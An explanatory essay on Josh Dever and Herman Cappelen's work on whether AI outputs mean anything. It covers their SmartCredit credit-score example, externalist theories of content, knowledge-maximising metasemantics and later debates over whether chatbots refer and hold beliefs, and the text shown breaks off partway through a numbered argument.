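# Josh Dever on metasemantics and whether AI systems mean anything

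## What does Dever ask about AI, and why not call talk of AI meaning loose talk?

Josh Dever is a professor of philosophy at the University of Texas at Austin. He works mainly on the philosophy of language, which studies how words come to stand for things and how sentences come to be true or false. His university page, *Joshua Dever*, also lists metaphysics, epistemology, ancient philosophy and logic among his interests. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1998 and spent much of the next two decades on technical questions about meaning, such as how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. His work on artificial intelligence is more recent. He has done all of it with co-authors, and it starts from the question of whether a number or sentence that an AI system puts out means anything, and if so, what makes it mean that.

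His usual co-author is Herman Cappelen of the University of Hong Kong, with whom he had already written several books on language. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gave their basic theory of how AI outputs could have meaning. A chapter, "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics", followed in 2023, and in 2025 they published "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" with the philosopher John Hawthorne. "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs" and "Introspective Machines" are shorter pieces on large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more. The most ambitious work, *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025), is a book manuscript that went online in April 2025 and defends the claim that systems like ChatGPT have minds. It does not seem to be out as a book yet. Cappelen's list of his own work, *Philosophy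 of AI*, gives it as forthcoming, and as late as August 2026 the *Publications* list of AI&Humanity-Lab, the group he directs in Hong Kong, had it under review at Oxford University Press.

### Lucie's credit score

The 2021 book centers on an invented example. Lucie applies online for a mortgage, fills in her financial history and provides the passwords to her social media accounts. A few minutes later the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which is very poor. A neural network that Cappelen and Dever call SmartCredit produced the score, and no human took part in the decision.

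A neural network consists of many small mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer, and each connection has a weight that sets how much it affects the result. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, which gives it about 150,000 connections, and its last layer always outputs a number between 1 and 1000.

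At first, the network's weights aren't suited to any particular task. The programmers then train the network on millions of old credit cases, each containing one person's demographic, financial and social media history and the score a human credit assessor gave that person. In each round, the programmers feed in a history, compare the network's output with the assessor's score and compute an error. The program calculates which small changes to its weights would have reduced the error and makes them. After enough rounds, its scores are close to the assessors' scores. With different training data, the same initial network could have been trained to sort people by political affiliation or guess their favourite films.

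Lucie has three questions for the bank:

1. What does the output "550" mean?
2. What makes it mean that?
3. Which other meaningful considerations led SmartCredit to it?

The bank can quickly tell Lucie that "550" is a credit score and represents how creditworthy she is. It has much more trouble with the question about considerations. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank tells her that the number has nothing to do with her by itself, and that only the network as a whole amounts to an assessment. She then asks whether it was her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can find each of these in the input, a list of about 100,000 integers, but after that it can only point to millions of arithmetical operations.

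The *content* of a sentence, thought or output is what it is about and what it says, and having content is what makes something capable of being true or false. Cappelen and Dever contrast one of Alan Turing's socks, which is not about anything, with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which is about a tower and a city and is true if the tower is in the city. If SmartCredit's output has content, that content is something like *Lucie is a poor credit risk*, and it could be false. *Semantics* covers the facts about which contents particular words, thoughts or outputs have. If "550" rates Lucie's creditworthiness, that is a semantic fact. *Metasemantics* is the account of why such facts hold. Lucie is asking for a metasemantics when she asks what makes "550" mean what it does, and the book concentrates on this question. Cappelen and Dever do not try to settle what any particular output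 means, and they mostly postpone the question of SmartCredit's reasons.

Cappelen and Dever do not engage with the best-known philosophical argument about AI, John Searle's Chinese Room, and they take a stand on it only indirectly. In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages in Chinese. The answers may be perfect, yet the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He wanted thought experiments to settle once and for all whether machines can understand. Cappelen and Dever instead take existing theories of how human language gets its content, see how far these fit machine learning systems, and repair them where they do not fit. They also set consciousness aside. The 2025 manuscript gives three reasons: the subject is too hard, the word may not refer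 to any one thing, and researchers have studied belief and planning in animals without settling questions about consciousness.

### Why opening up the system does not help

When Lucie asked what makes "550" a credit score, the bank's instinct was to show her the inside of SmartCredit. Looking inside some programs does explain what their output means. Cappelen and Dever give a few lines of Python code that test whether a number is prime. Given 5009, the program tries to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5008, finds none that goes in evenly, and prints "5009 is a prime number". A prime number is one with no such divisor, so anyone who reads the code can see why the output means what it does. Nobody can do the same with SmartCredit, because a reader of its 150,000 weights finds nothing that has to do with credit, as opposed to politics or films.

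The contrast is a little less clear than it looks, as Cappelen and Dever partly concede in a footnote in the book. The explanation assumes that the percent sign in the code stands for the remainder after division, which also needs explaining. They suggest looking to the program's lower-level architecture for this. One could equally say that the sign stands for a remainder because the people who designed and use Python treat it that way, in which case even the transparent program gets some of its meaning from outside.

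Cappelen and Dever want to go in that direction anyway. They observe that humans are neural networks too, and that someone who looks inside a skull for the meaning of a sentence will be as disappointed as Lucie. Philosophers have long had an alternative called *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on history, surroundings and community. *Internalism* is the view that content depends only on what is inside the speaker or system. Three cases from the 1970s did the most to make externalism respectable.

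In Saul Kripke's case about names, someone has heard of Richard Feynman in the marketplace, knows only that he is a famous physicist, and cannot remember who mentioned him. That description fits many people, but when this speaker uses the name, it refers to Feynman. Kripke thinks a chain of speakers secures the reference. Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to friends, and the name passed from speaker to speaker until it reached the marketplace. The speaker need not know anything about the chain.

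The most famous case is Hilary Putnam's (1973). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and seas looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated to XYZ. The people there call it "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* sets the case in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have known the chemistry. An Earthling and a twin may have the same thoughts and images in their heads when they use the word, but the Earthling still refers to H2O and the twin to XYZ. Putnam (1975) sums this up in *The meaning of 'meaning'* with his well-known slogan that meanings "ain't in the head".

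In 1979 Tyler Burge added the speaker's community to the things that determine what a word means. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts that he was wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and life history, in a community that differs only in how other people use "arthritis". They apply it to a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. In that community his word does not mean arthritis, and he may well be right when he says he has "arthritis" in his thigh.

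Not everyone accepts these conclusions. In *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, Gertler (2012) reported no consensus, with only a bare majority of philosophers in a 2009 survey calling themselves externalists. Cappelen and Dever take externalism to be the better theory for people, without arguing for it afresh, and propose extending it to machines. They also allow that internal states may help determine meaning, so their claim is that nobody should look at internal states alone.

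Cappelen and Dever compare meaning with money to show what goes wrong when people look for meaning inside a system. Researchers who wanted to know what makes things valuable could study dollar bills, krone coins and gold doubloons under a microscope, from the atoms up to the ridges on the coins, and never find the value, because it comes from how people treat the money. (Gold is still worth something when melted down, but that too depends on people wanting it.) They add that even if social facts are ultimately physical facts, the useful explanation is still the social one. The comparison doesn't prove that content works like value, but it shows that a property can be real even if a thorough search of an object's parts doesn't find it. So if there is no creditworthiness in the weights, it doesn't follow that the output means nothing.

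### Alfred's objection

All this assumes that there is some meaning to explain. When Cappelen and Dever approached people who build AI systems, the conversations were friendly, but they had the impression that their hosts regarded them as lunchtime entertainment. They based a character on this reaction, an AI engineer named Alfred who spends a chapter telling a philosopher that he has no use for a theory of content.

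Alfred first argues that "the output means Lucie is a high risk" is loose talk, and that the bank should act on the number because it comes from highly reliable software. The philosopher responds with higher-stakes cases. A doctor removed a mole because SkinVision, an app that assesses photographs of skin, *said* it was probably malignant. A judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because a program called COMPAS *said* he was likely to reoffend. The philosopher asks whether these decisions were baseless if the programs said nothing. Alfred thinks they weren't. In his view, the doctor and the judge did the saying and merely phrased it sloppily.

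This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why SkinVision's printed output, "Malignancy chance = 73%", matches what the doctor then tells the patient. Alfred says that the designers labelled the outputs to help doctors, which pushes him to the new view that the real speaker is the programmer. On this view, when a beginner's program prints "Hello World", the programmer is greeting the world, and SkinVision is a more roundabout version of the same thing.

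The philosopher then asks about a perverse programmer who leaves the mole detector alone but replaces its malignancy message with "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If outputs mean whatever the programmer wants them to mean, SkinVision is now terrible legal software. Alfred finds this absurd. He objects that the whole training history shaped the network into a medical detector, and changing a label cannot undo that.

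Alfred's protest is a good one, but in making it he gives up his position, because he has just explained what the network is *for* by its history, as an externalist would. The philosopher concedes that the example is slightly flawed, because the printed words already have a meaning in English, whoever or whatever prints them. So he offers an example without words, a stop-sign detector for cars that only blinks a red light. He asks whether the company has built a very bad giraffe detector if the programmer privately decides that the light will signal giraffes but changes no code. Alfred agrees that secret plans like this cannot settle the matter.

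He could have replied that the meaning comes not from any single programmer but from the whole practice of the firm, the doctors, the patients and the people who labelled the training images. That reply would hold however perverse one employee was. But it is hard to see how it would help him, since a printed sentence also owes its meaning to the people who use the language, and nobody concludes that the sentence itself means nothing.

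In his last and more radical defence, Alfred compares his products to hammers. The philosopher answers that nobody uses a hammer to find anything out, whereas SkinVision and COMPAS are tools for getting information, as a language is. Alfred then denies that information is the point. When a pedestrian detector beeps, he cares only that the driver swerves, not whether the beep *means* that there is a pedestrian. In the finished self-driving car, there will be no driver to inform. On this view, the role of outputs is to cause people and machines to do the right thing.

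The philosopher asks what determines "the right thing" for the car to do. A car that takes its passengers to the right place has to go where they want to go, so they must be able to tell it where that is. This again looks like content, now in the car's input rather than its output. Alfred imagines a car that consults the passenger's calendar and "figures out" the destination. When the philosopher questions that phrase, Alfred says he can paraphrase it away too, by saying that the car will simply end up where the passenger ought to be. The philosopher grants that one could also describe human beings as "lumbering obstacles" to steer around, without mentioning what they believe or want, but says that something would be lost. He argues that if talk of content is exactly as dispensable for AI systems as it is for people, that is reason enough to try to work it out for AI systems, and Alfred agrees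 to hear more.

Cappelen and Dever say they have not refuted him, and they are right, because the parity with people is the weakest step in the dialogue. Without talk of beliefs and desires, people would be far less able to predict what their neighbours will do. It is much less obvious what the bank would lose if it treated "550" as a sign of trouble, the way a sailor treats a falling barometer, rather than as something it is being told. In support of the parity, they argue that people take content seriously in humans, and not in calculators, because humans act in complicated ways that content helps to make sense of, and that advanced AI systems also act in complicated ways that their microstructure does not explain. That may be true of a chatbot, but SmartCredit only produces a number between 1 and 1000.

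They have a fair point about the burden of proof, because companies present their systems as things that tell, suggest and decide, without any theory to justify this. But someone who thinks the outputs have no content is also making a substantive claim, and needs to explain what content is and why these systems lack it.

### Do people take it back?

Four years later, in the 2025 manuscript, Cappelen and Dever answered the loose-talk charge more directly. They treat it as a claim about how people speak, and test whether talk of AI meaning has the features of loose talk found elsewhere. For example, "Dinner will be served in an hour" is loose because nobody who says it means exactly 3,600 seconds.

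Their main test is whether speakers back down when questioned. Someone who complains that the refrigerator is angry today will, if asked whether refrigerators can get angry, say no, the ice machine is broken. Someone who reports that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will, if asked whether ChatGPT really tells people things, say yes, and mention how detailed the directions were. Loose talk also allows words that make it stricter or looser. Dinner can be ready in *roughly* an hour, but "Claude roughly answered my question" can only mean that the answer was a bit off the point, not that the chatbot Claude did something resembling answering. And if one person says "Simon answered our question" and another adds "So did Claude", the second remark takes its verb from the first. The verb would then be loose for Claude only if it was also loose for Simon, and nobody had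 any reason to speak loosely about Simon.

The loose-talk view is also odd because people who round off times can give them exactly, but hardly anyone ever states the strict truth that "Claude answered me" is supposed to be shorthand for.

The exchanges are invented, though most readers will probably recognise them. They make it hard to believe that chatbot users are speaking loosely. They don't show that the users are right, since people can speak literally and still be mistaken, but Cappelen and Dever ask only that the evidence count as decent, not decisive. The evidence also applies less well to Lucie's case. If a bank clerk who says "the computer says you're a 550" is asked "does it really *say* that?", the clerk might easily answer, "No, that's just the number that comes up."

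## How could an AI system's output come to mean something?

Suppose the clerk is wrong, and the output of SmartCredit, the bank's software, does mean something about Lucie. An externalist then has to find the facts outside SmartCredit that give its output content. Philosophers have several such theories for people, but Cappelen and Dever think none of them fits SmartCredit without changes, because each relies on something that people have and SmartCredit lacks.

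Kripke's chain of speakers needs a first naming, or baptism, and each later speaker must intend to use the name for whoever the previous speaker used it for. Nobody held a baptism for SmartCredit, and SmartCredit has no intentions to refer to anyone. Other externalists appeal to evolution. They hold that a state of a frog's brain is about flies because similar states helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, but SmartCredit has no ancestors.

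*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that chatbots' outputs have no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions that chatbots lack and that deferring to human speakers cannot replace. Cappelen and Dever instead fault existing theories of content. Philosophers had only people to study, so they wrote human details into these theories, and some of those details may not matter. In the book, Cappelen and Dever propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means taking a theory that works for people, asking what each human detail does in it, and replacing that detail with a broader description that a machine could also satisfy. For example, Donald Davidson thought that a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best sense of what the speaker perceives and does. For a system without eyes or hands, one might replace perception and action with data coming in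 and data going out.

This could easily become too permissive. In their later chapter, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth points out that the rock has no beliefs, takes part in no conventions and stands in no chain of speakers. Alex replies that those are human requirements, and that rocks say things by having quartz crystals in certain places. This reply is clearly inadequate, and Cappelen and Dever explain why by comparing content to recessions. Creatures with no banks or money could still have a recession if their bartering fell off. They couldn't have one because they all needed haircuts, since a recession is a slowdown in economic growth and haircuts have nothing to do with that. Similarly, if a claim's content is a matter of the conditions under which it is true, then whatever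 produces that content has to be able to explain why the claim has those conditions and not others, which the position of some quartz can't do.

### A rule for choosing a theory

That removes the silly candidates but leaves many serious ones. Choosing among them requires an account of why a particular metasemantics is correct for a particular speaker or system, which Cappelen and Dever call a *meta-metasemantics*. They illustrate it with the name "Aristotle". According to the metasemantics, the name refers to Aristotle because he stands at the start of the chain of uses. A meta-metasemantics would explain why the chain matters more than the descriptions speakers associate with the name. One possible answer is that people use names to pass on information about distant things they know only imperfectly, and the chain makes names better at this.

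The question only arises if different languages can get their meanings in different ways. Cappelen and Dever think they can, because Kripke and Burge argued from how people actually treat words, and people might have treated them differently. If people didn't care where a name came from and didn't accept correction from experts, an internalist theory would fit their language. Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks this overstates the case. He suggests that a creature may need the right relations to its surroundings to mean anything at all, even if internal facts then settle which of its words mean the same. This correction seems fair, but it does little to undermine the project, since the details of the correct theory could still differ between people and machines.

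Cappelen and Dever adapt their rule from an idea in Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), which they explain with a case about two women, Bea and Ceres. A man looks at Bea and forms several badly founded, false beliefs about her. By luck, they are all true of Ceres, whom he has never had anything to do with. If the right interpretation were the one that made most of his beliefs true, he would be thinking about Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson proposes maximising knowledge instead. Lucky guesses are not knowledge, so taking the beliefs to be about Ceres does not give him any. If they are about Bea, he at least knows what he can see, such as that she is in front of him.

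In Williamson's version, the knowledge that counts belongs to the person being interpreted. This is awkward for SmartCredit, which may not know anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore count the knowledge of the interpreters, meaning the people who use the output. On their view, which they call *interpreter-centred knowledge maximisation*, the correct metasemantics for a system is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. This is a natural change, since people build such systems to find things out, but it has large consequences because it makes users' interests relevant to what an output means.

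Eklund doubts that knowledge maximisation belongs on a higher level. If something has to make a metasemantics correct, then presumably something has to make *that* correct, and so on. Cappelen and Dever accept this endless hierarchy and see only a practical limit to how far anyone can follow it. Eklund replies that many philosophers would consider such a chain impossible if each level depends on the next. He suggests treating knowledge maximisation as a very general metasemantics from which the more specific theories follow. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider a single all-purpose theory and wonder how much of the disagreement is about terminology. They mainly worry that such a theory would hide useful generalisations about particular kinds of language. Lucie doesn't need this dispute resolved, because knowledge maximisation would lead to the same theory for SmartCredit on either view.

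### What ties the output to risk?

Suppose a version of SmartCredit prints "Lucie is high risk". This output has a predicate, "high risk", and a name, "Lucie", and somehow applies the predicate to the name. Cappelen and Dever treat these as three separate problems and use a different theory for each.

They begin with the predicate and adapt Kripke's idea of a baptism, which ties a word to a thing for the first time. They call this *anchoring*. Training can anchor SmartCredit's output because the assessors' labels, "high risk" or "not high risk", connect that output to being high risk, whatever a programmer privately hopes to detect. SmartCredit therefore gets its content from assessors whose words "high risk" already meant something.

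Real training data are messier than this, and Cappelen and Dever discuss data that include mislabelled and made-up cases. A few wrong labels are not much of a problem, since Kripke already allowed that people could name gold from a pile of samples that included some other metal, as long as nearly all of the pile was gold. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose the assessors marked everyone from one neighbourhood as high risk, whatever their record. The network's output could then mean *high risk*, which would make it false of many people there, or *high risk or from that neighbourhood*, which would make it accurate. Anyone who calls the system biased is assuming the first reading. An anchoring theory can support that reading if it ties the output to what the assessors meant by their label rather than to the people they applied it to.

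The same move helps with invented cases. A made-up file has no real borrower behind it, so nobody can point to a sample. But an assessor can still judge that a person with this history *would* be high risk, and the network can learn from that judgement. However, this leaves even less of Kripke's original picture, because the output's meaning no longer depends on contact with actual instances and comes mostly from human concepts.

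### How the error measure could change the meaning

Training also requires a way of measuring how wrong an output is. Suppose the network attaches probabilities to its verdicts, and an applicant is in fact high risk. If the network gives "high risk" a probability of 0.01, it is badly wrong, and at 0.001 it is wrong with even more confidence. The measure has to specify how much worse the second error is than the first.

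The *Brier score* squares the gap between each probability and the truth. Each of the book's figures is the sum of the squared gaps for both labels, "high risk" and "not high risk", so the penalty for giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 is 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.9602. (The book's formula has only one term, which would halve the figures but leave the percentage change the same.) *Log-loss* is the negative logarithm, here in base 10, of the probability the network gave to the correct answer.

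| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier penalty | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |
| Increase | under 2% | 50% |

The Brier score penalizes extremely wrong predictions hardly more than very wrong ones, whereas log-loss penalizes them much more, and its penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero. Programmers who choose log-loss therefore put much more pressure on the network to get rid of rare but very confident mistakes.

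The choice of error measure could affect what the output means. Suppose most bitcoin speculators in the training data are high risk, but a few are safe. A network trained with the Brier score might learn to call every speculator high risk, and be confidently wrong about the few. Log-loss might lead it to learn the exceptions. The Brier network's outputs would then fit the property of being high risk with some errors, and would perfectly fit the stranger property of being a *bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator*. If the training labels determine what the output means, it means "high risk". If the property the finished network sorts by determines the meaning, the output means the stranger property, and an engineer's choice of error measure has changed its meaning.

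Cappelen and Dever use their rule to decide which theory of anchoring is right, since looking harder at the network won't settle it. The answer depends on the bank's setting and policy. Suppose a bank has almost no customers who are speculators. If the output means "high risk", the staff learn what they want to know about nearly everybody, and the odd category would be a pointless complication. Now suppose a bank has many speculators and a policy of refusing them all. This bank acts on the odd category, and reading the output that way gives it knowledge in cases where "high risk" would give it false beliefs.

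### Why is the output about Lucie?

The name "Lucie" needs a different treatment, because SmartCredit has not picked it up from earlier speakers with the intention of using it as they did. It has a file of data from her application and accounts. Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to Gareth Evans, who held in 1973 that a body of information is about its *dominant source*, the object from which the most important part of it causally derives. In one of his examples, an impostor replaces Napoleon. If the switch had happened late in Napoleon's career, historians' information would still come mainly from the real Napoleon, and they would have some false beliefs about him. If it had happened early enough, their information would be mainly about the impostor.

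François Recanati later developed a theory of *mental files*, in which a person keeps information about an object in a file and adds to it through relations such as seeing the object or hearing about it. These relations are "epistemically rewarding" because they let the person learn about the object. SmartCredit can't see Lucie, but if we abstract from human perception, an online form and a bank record can serve the same purpose, because they too carry information from her.

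On this account, the file can be about Lucie even if much of it is false. If her salary is out of date and her bank has recorded someone else's late payments as hers, SmartCredit has false information about her. But if an employee uploads a neighbour's entire history under Lucie's name, the verdict is about the neighbour. That verdict may be true, and the bank makes the mistake by writing to Lucie.

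Which part of a file matters most depends on what people want from it. Suppose Lucie's sister runs Lucie's social media accounts. A lender cares mostly about the financial records, so for the lender the file is about Lucie. A film distributor deciding what to advertise would care about the accounts, so for the distributor the same file might be about the sister. In *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, Łukasz Mścisławski (2022) adds that the rule has to specify whether to maximise general or specific knowledge.

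Letting content vary with users' interests has a harmless parallel in ordinary speech. "The station is nearby" can be true when a driver says it and false when someone on crutches does. The case of the two banks is more troubling. They could run identical software on identical applicants, and a safe speculator would get a false verdict from one and a true verdict from the other. The first bank could make its next verdict true by adopting a stupider lending policy. Lucie is an interpreter too, and she wants to know whether she is a bad risk, whatever the bank thinks of bitcoin. We need to know whose knowledge should count when she and the bank read the same output before the rule can settle the disputes that matter most. We could count everyone affected, but then the bank's policy would no longer be enough to fix the meaning.

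### From a list to a claim

Even if the output picks out Lucie and the property of being high risk, that isn't enough for it to mean that she is high risk. A list of "Lucie" and "high risk" also picks out both, and a list is neither true nor false. Something has to apply the property to her, which philosophers call *predication*. Cappelen and Dever start from the work of Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who deny that propositions represent the world by themselves. On their view, representation comes from thinkers' acts of predication.

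SmartCredit doesn't obviously perform mental acts, so Cappelen and Dever ask what makes something an act of predication. They propose that a state predicates if its function is to produce judgements that guide action. Evolution may have given states this function in people, and design and training can do so in SmartCredit, since the system is meant to produce verdicts that the bank acts on. Mścisławski considers it a strong advantage of this approach that it doesn't require any particular architecture, such as one neuron for Lucie, another for risk and a connection that joins them.

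The book also mentions Swampman, Davidson's imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary past, yet it seems to have thoughts. Eklund argues that this example already shows the need for a more general theory of content, and does so better than AI, because Swampman is so much like a person. With an AI system, a sceptic can always say that it is just convenient to treat it as if it had content. Swampman is also a problem for the proposal to add training to evolution as a source of functions. The proposal allows SmartCredit to have content but still denies it to Swampman, which has neither kind of history.

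Dever and Cappelen disagree about commitment. People can say something without committing themselves to it. Someone who says "If Lucie is high risk, we should refuse her" hasn't claimed that she is. Soames holds that predicating a property of an object is neutral, and that commitment is a further step. Hanks holds that predication already commits the thinker to the object's having the property, and that cases like the conditional need special treatment. Dever is sympathetic to Hanks's view, which implies that a theory of how SmartCredit predicates "high risk" of Lucie also explains how it commits itself to her being high risk. Cappelen doubts that *assertion*, the act of committing oneself to a claim, is a useful category even for people. If he is right, there may be no special act of commitment to look for, in the software or in the bank manager. The account of predication by function is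 compatible with either view, so Dever and Cappelen can both accept it.

### Is this one theory, and does it explain content?

The book uses Kripke for the predicate, Evans and Recanati for the name, and an account of functions for predication. Mścisławski praises how clearly it presents the externalist arguments, but thinks it doesn't adequately justify switching between these approaches. Cappelen and Dever seem to him to drop each approach when it gives unsatisfactory results and move on to the next, without making clear whether the failure is permanent.

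The book has a partial answer. Cappelen and Dever are pluralists about metasemantics, so they don't expect one mechanism to account for every kind of expression, since names and predicates, for example, do different jobs. They also give reasons for using functions to explain predication. But pluralism makes the rule for choosing between mechanisms more important, and the book applies that rule much more fully to the bitcoin case than to choices such as the one between Kripke's and Evans's theories of names. Nikhil Mahant's review in the *Philosophical Quarterly* describes the book's contribution as "high-level, framework observations" about how to explain AI content. That is about right, and close to what Cappelen and Dever intended, since they offer worked illustrations rather than a finished theory of SmartCredit.

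Mścisławski also complains that Cappelen and Dever never define content. Their explanation in terms of aboutness and truth is enough to show that a sentence about the Eiffel Tower has content and a sock doesn't, but it doesn't tell someone who doubts that SmartCredit has content what the system is supposed to have. This matters for the rule because interpreters are meant to gain knowledge by taking the output to mean something, which requires their own beliefs to have content already. The rule therefore can't explain where content comes from in general. Cappelen and Dever can accept this for SmartCredit, because they only need to explain how a machine gets content in a world where people already have it.

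A worse problem is that people can gain knowledge from things that have no content, as a sailor does from a falling barometer. If the bank learns about Lucie from "550" in that way, the knowledge it gains doesn't show that the output has content. Interpreters can use the rule to choose a theory of content if the output has content, but they need a separate argument that it does.

Near the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever consider a rival of this kind, which they call "No-Content-Just-Evidence". They object that a system's past agreement with the facts may be a coincidence, which gives no reason to trust it on new cases. They also point to bias and to adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input that make a network give a very different answer. These are good reasons to be careful with the evidence, but they count equally against reading the output as a claim, because if SmartCredit's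 record is a coincidence, nobody gains knowledge by believing its claims either.

On the rival view, it is hard to say how the output itself could be mistaken. If a barometer falls and the day stays fine, the fall was misleading but not false. Similarly, if "550" is only evidence and Lucie repays every loan she ever takes out, she can complain that the bank drew a bad conclusion from the number, but not that the number was wrong about her.

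## Do chatbots mean what they say, and do they believe it?

SmartCredit's output could mean "high risk" because credit assessors had put that label on the old files it learned from. No assessor tells a large language model (LLM) which people are high risk or which birds are geese. For most of its training, an LLM predicts the next word in ordinary text and is corrected only by the word that actually came next. Companies later train it on people's ratings of its answers, but this doesn't tie individual words to things either. The 2021 account of anchoring therefore doesn't apply to LLMs without changes.

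The 2021 book's rule for choosing a theory can still be applied, since it depends only on which reading would give users the most knowledge. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, applied it to GPT-4 and concluded that the model's outputs don't currently mean anything. Under a rule like this, the verdict could vary between models, because people learn more from a better chatbot.

### Borrowed reference

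Many externalists start instead with the LLM's training text. People who knew the mathematician Giuseppe Peano wrote about him, others read those accounts and wrote more, and an LLM picks up the name "Peano" at the end of this chain. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that this history may be enough for an LLM's words to refer. If so, a chatbot that writes "Peano taught in Bologna" has written something false about Peano, who taught in Turin. Steffen Koch has made a similar argument from Kripke's theory of names and extended it to words for natural and social kinds.

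The weak point is intention, since Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as earlier speakers did. Ostertag (2025) describes two ways around this. Either LLMs have the right sort of intentions, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open, or Kripke was wrong to make deference to other speakers a condition of reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, accepts neither. It compares reading a chatbot's answers to reading the future in a sheep's liver, where people can interpret the patterns but nobody intended to refer to anything by them. The comparison is a little unfair, because people's talk about Peano helped shape the chatbot's sentence, and no one's talk about the future shaped the liver. Green instead objects, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial.

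In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as names, but warn against generalising from it. This seems right even by externalist standards, since a chain of uses leads from "Peano" back to a man, but the chain for "unless" has nothing comparable at its start.

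Even for names, it doesn't follow that the chatbot itself refers to anyone. A photocopy of a page about Peano is about Peano, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use "bibliotechnism" for the view that LLMs, like photocopiers or printing presses, pass on information but can't create new content. They first defend it, arguing that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from human text. But LLMs sometimes introduce a new name for a new thing, and then no earlier text supplies the reference. This would be easy to explain if LLMs had beliefs, desires and intentions, and could introduce a name as a person does.

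An LLM turns words into long lists of numbers, called vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors can be about dogs or rainstorms if the model has only seen text. They think so, provided that training gave the model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. Their proposal is closer to the 2021 book's use of functions than to its use of Kripke.

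Cappelen and Dever argue the externalist side in "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs", a chapter in *Communicating with AI* (2026), edited by Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. The collection also includes "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless", by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye.

### English words, alien contents

Most people in this debate assume that if an LLM's English sentences mean anything, they mean what they would mean in English. Cappelen and Dever question this in their chapter on alien content. GPT-3, an early LLM, learned largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The conventions of English may fix what GPT-3's sentences mean, but what it means by "snow is white" may instead depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text. The sentence might then have *alien content*, which is content that no human language or thought currently expresses. It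 might not even be true or false, and might only constrain probabilities in some way.

They offer this as a possibility, but their own earlier rule counts against it here, because people learn things from a chatbot's sentences by reading them as English. Nobody has learned anything by reading them as constraints on probabilities.

Their data-mining example is more convincing. People in a community are dying younger and no one knows why, so researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. It finds a crucial factor and points to some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, but it might also be something that fits no human category, such as "disease" or "violence", in which case people couldn't translate the output.

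Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with alien content. The first, *bridging*, is to find a human content that is close enough. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but a listener who treats one as the other will understand well enough. The second, *integration*, is to acquire the alien content. Someone could define a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but achieves little, because the word only describes the feature from outside. It would be better for "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the system explaining how the word got that meaning, much as the arthritis patient's word means what his doctors mean by it. But the patient defers to his doctors because they know more than he does, and Cappelen and Dever weren't sure that an AI system can know anything.

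The possibility of alien content also complicates their reply that quartz crystals can't make a rock say anything. That reply works only if content is a matter of truth conditions, and very alien content might not be. In that case they would ask what contents are *for*. They imagine an AI that helps guide the economy, with outputs that represent probabilities over strategies in certain games. We could count these as contents if doing so best explained how well the system does its job. This test is much looser, since we can also judge a thermostat's settings by how well they heat the house, and few people think a thermostat is saying anything.

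### From "it answered me" to beliefs

When Cappelen and Dever wrote the chapter, they thought that AI systems plausibly lack beliefs and desires, and described them as tools for extending human knowledge. They had put the chapter online by January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023, according to Cappelen's list of talks, they gave a talk in London called "ChatGPT Has Beliefs". In 2025, they claimed in the manuscript of *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

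The systems had obviously changed a lot by then, but so had the method. In the chapter, it took a controversial argument about metasemantics to get from an AI's printing "Lucie is high risk" to its meaning that Lucie is high risk. In the manuscript, Cappelen and Dever start from what users can see for themselves:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells people that it is Paris.
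2. Anything that understands English questions knows what the words mean. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
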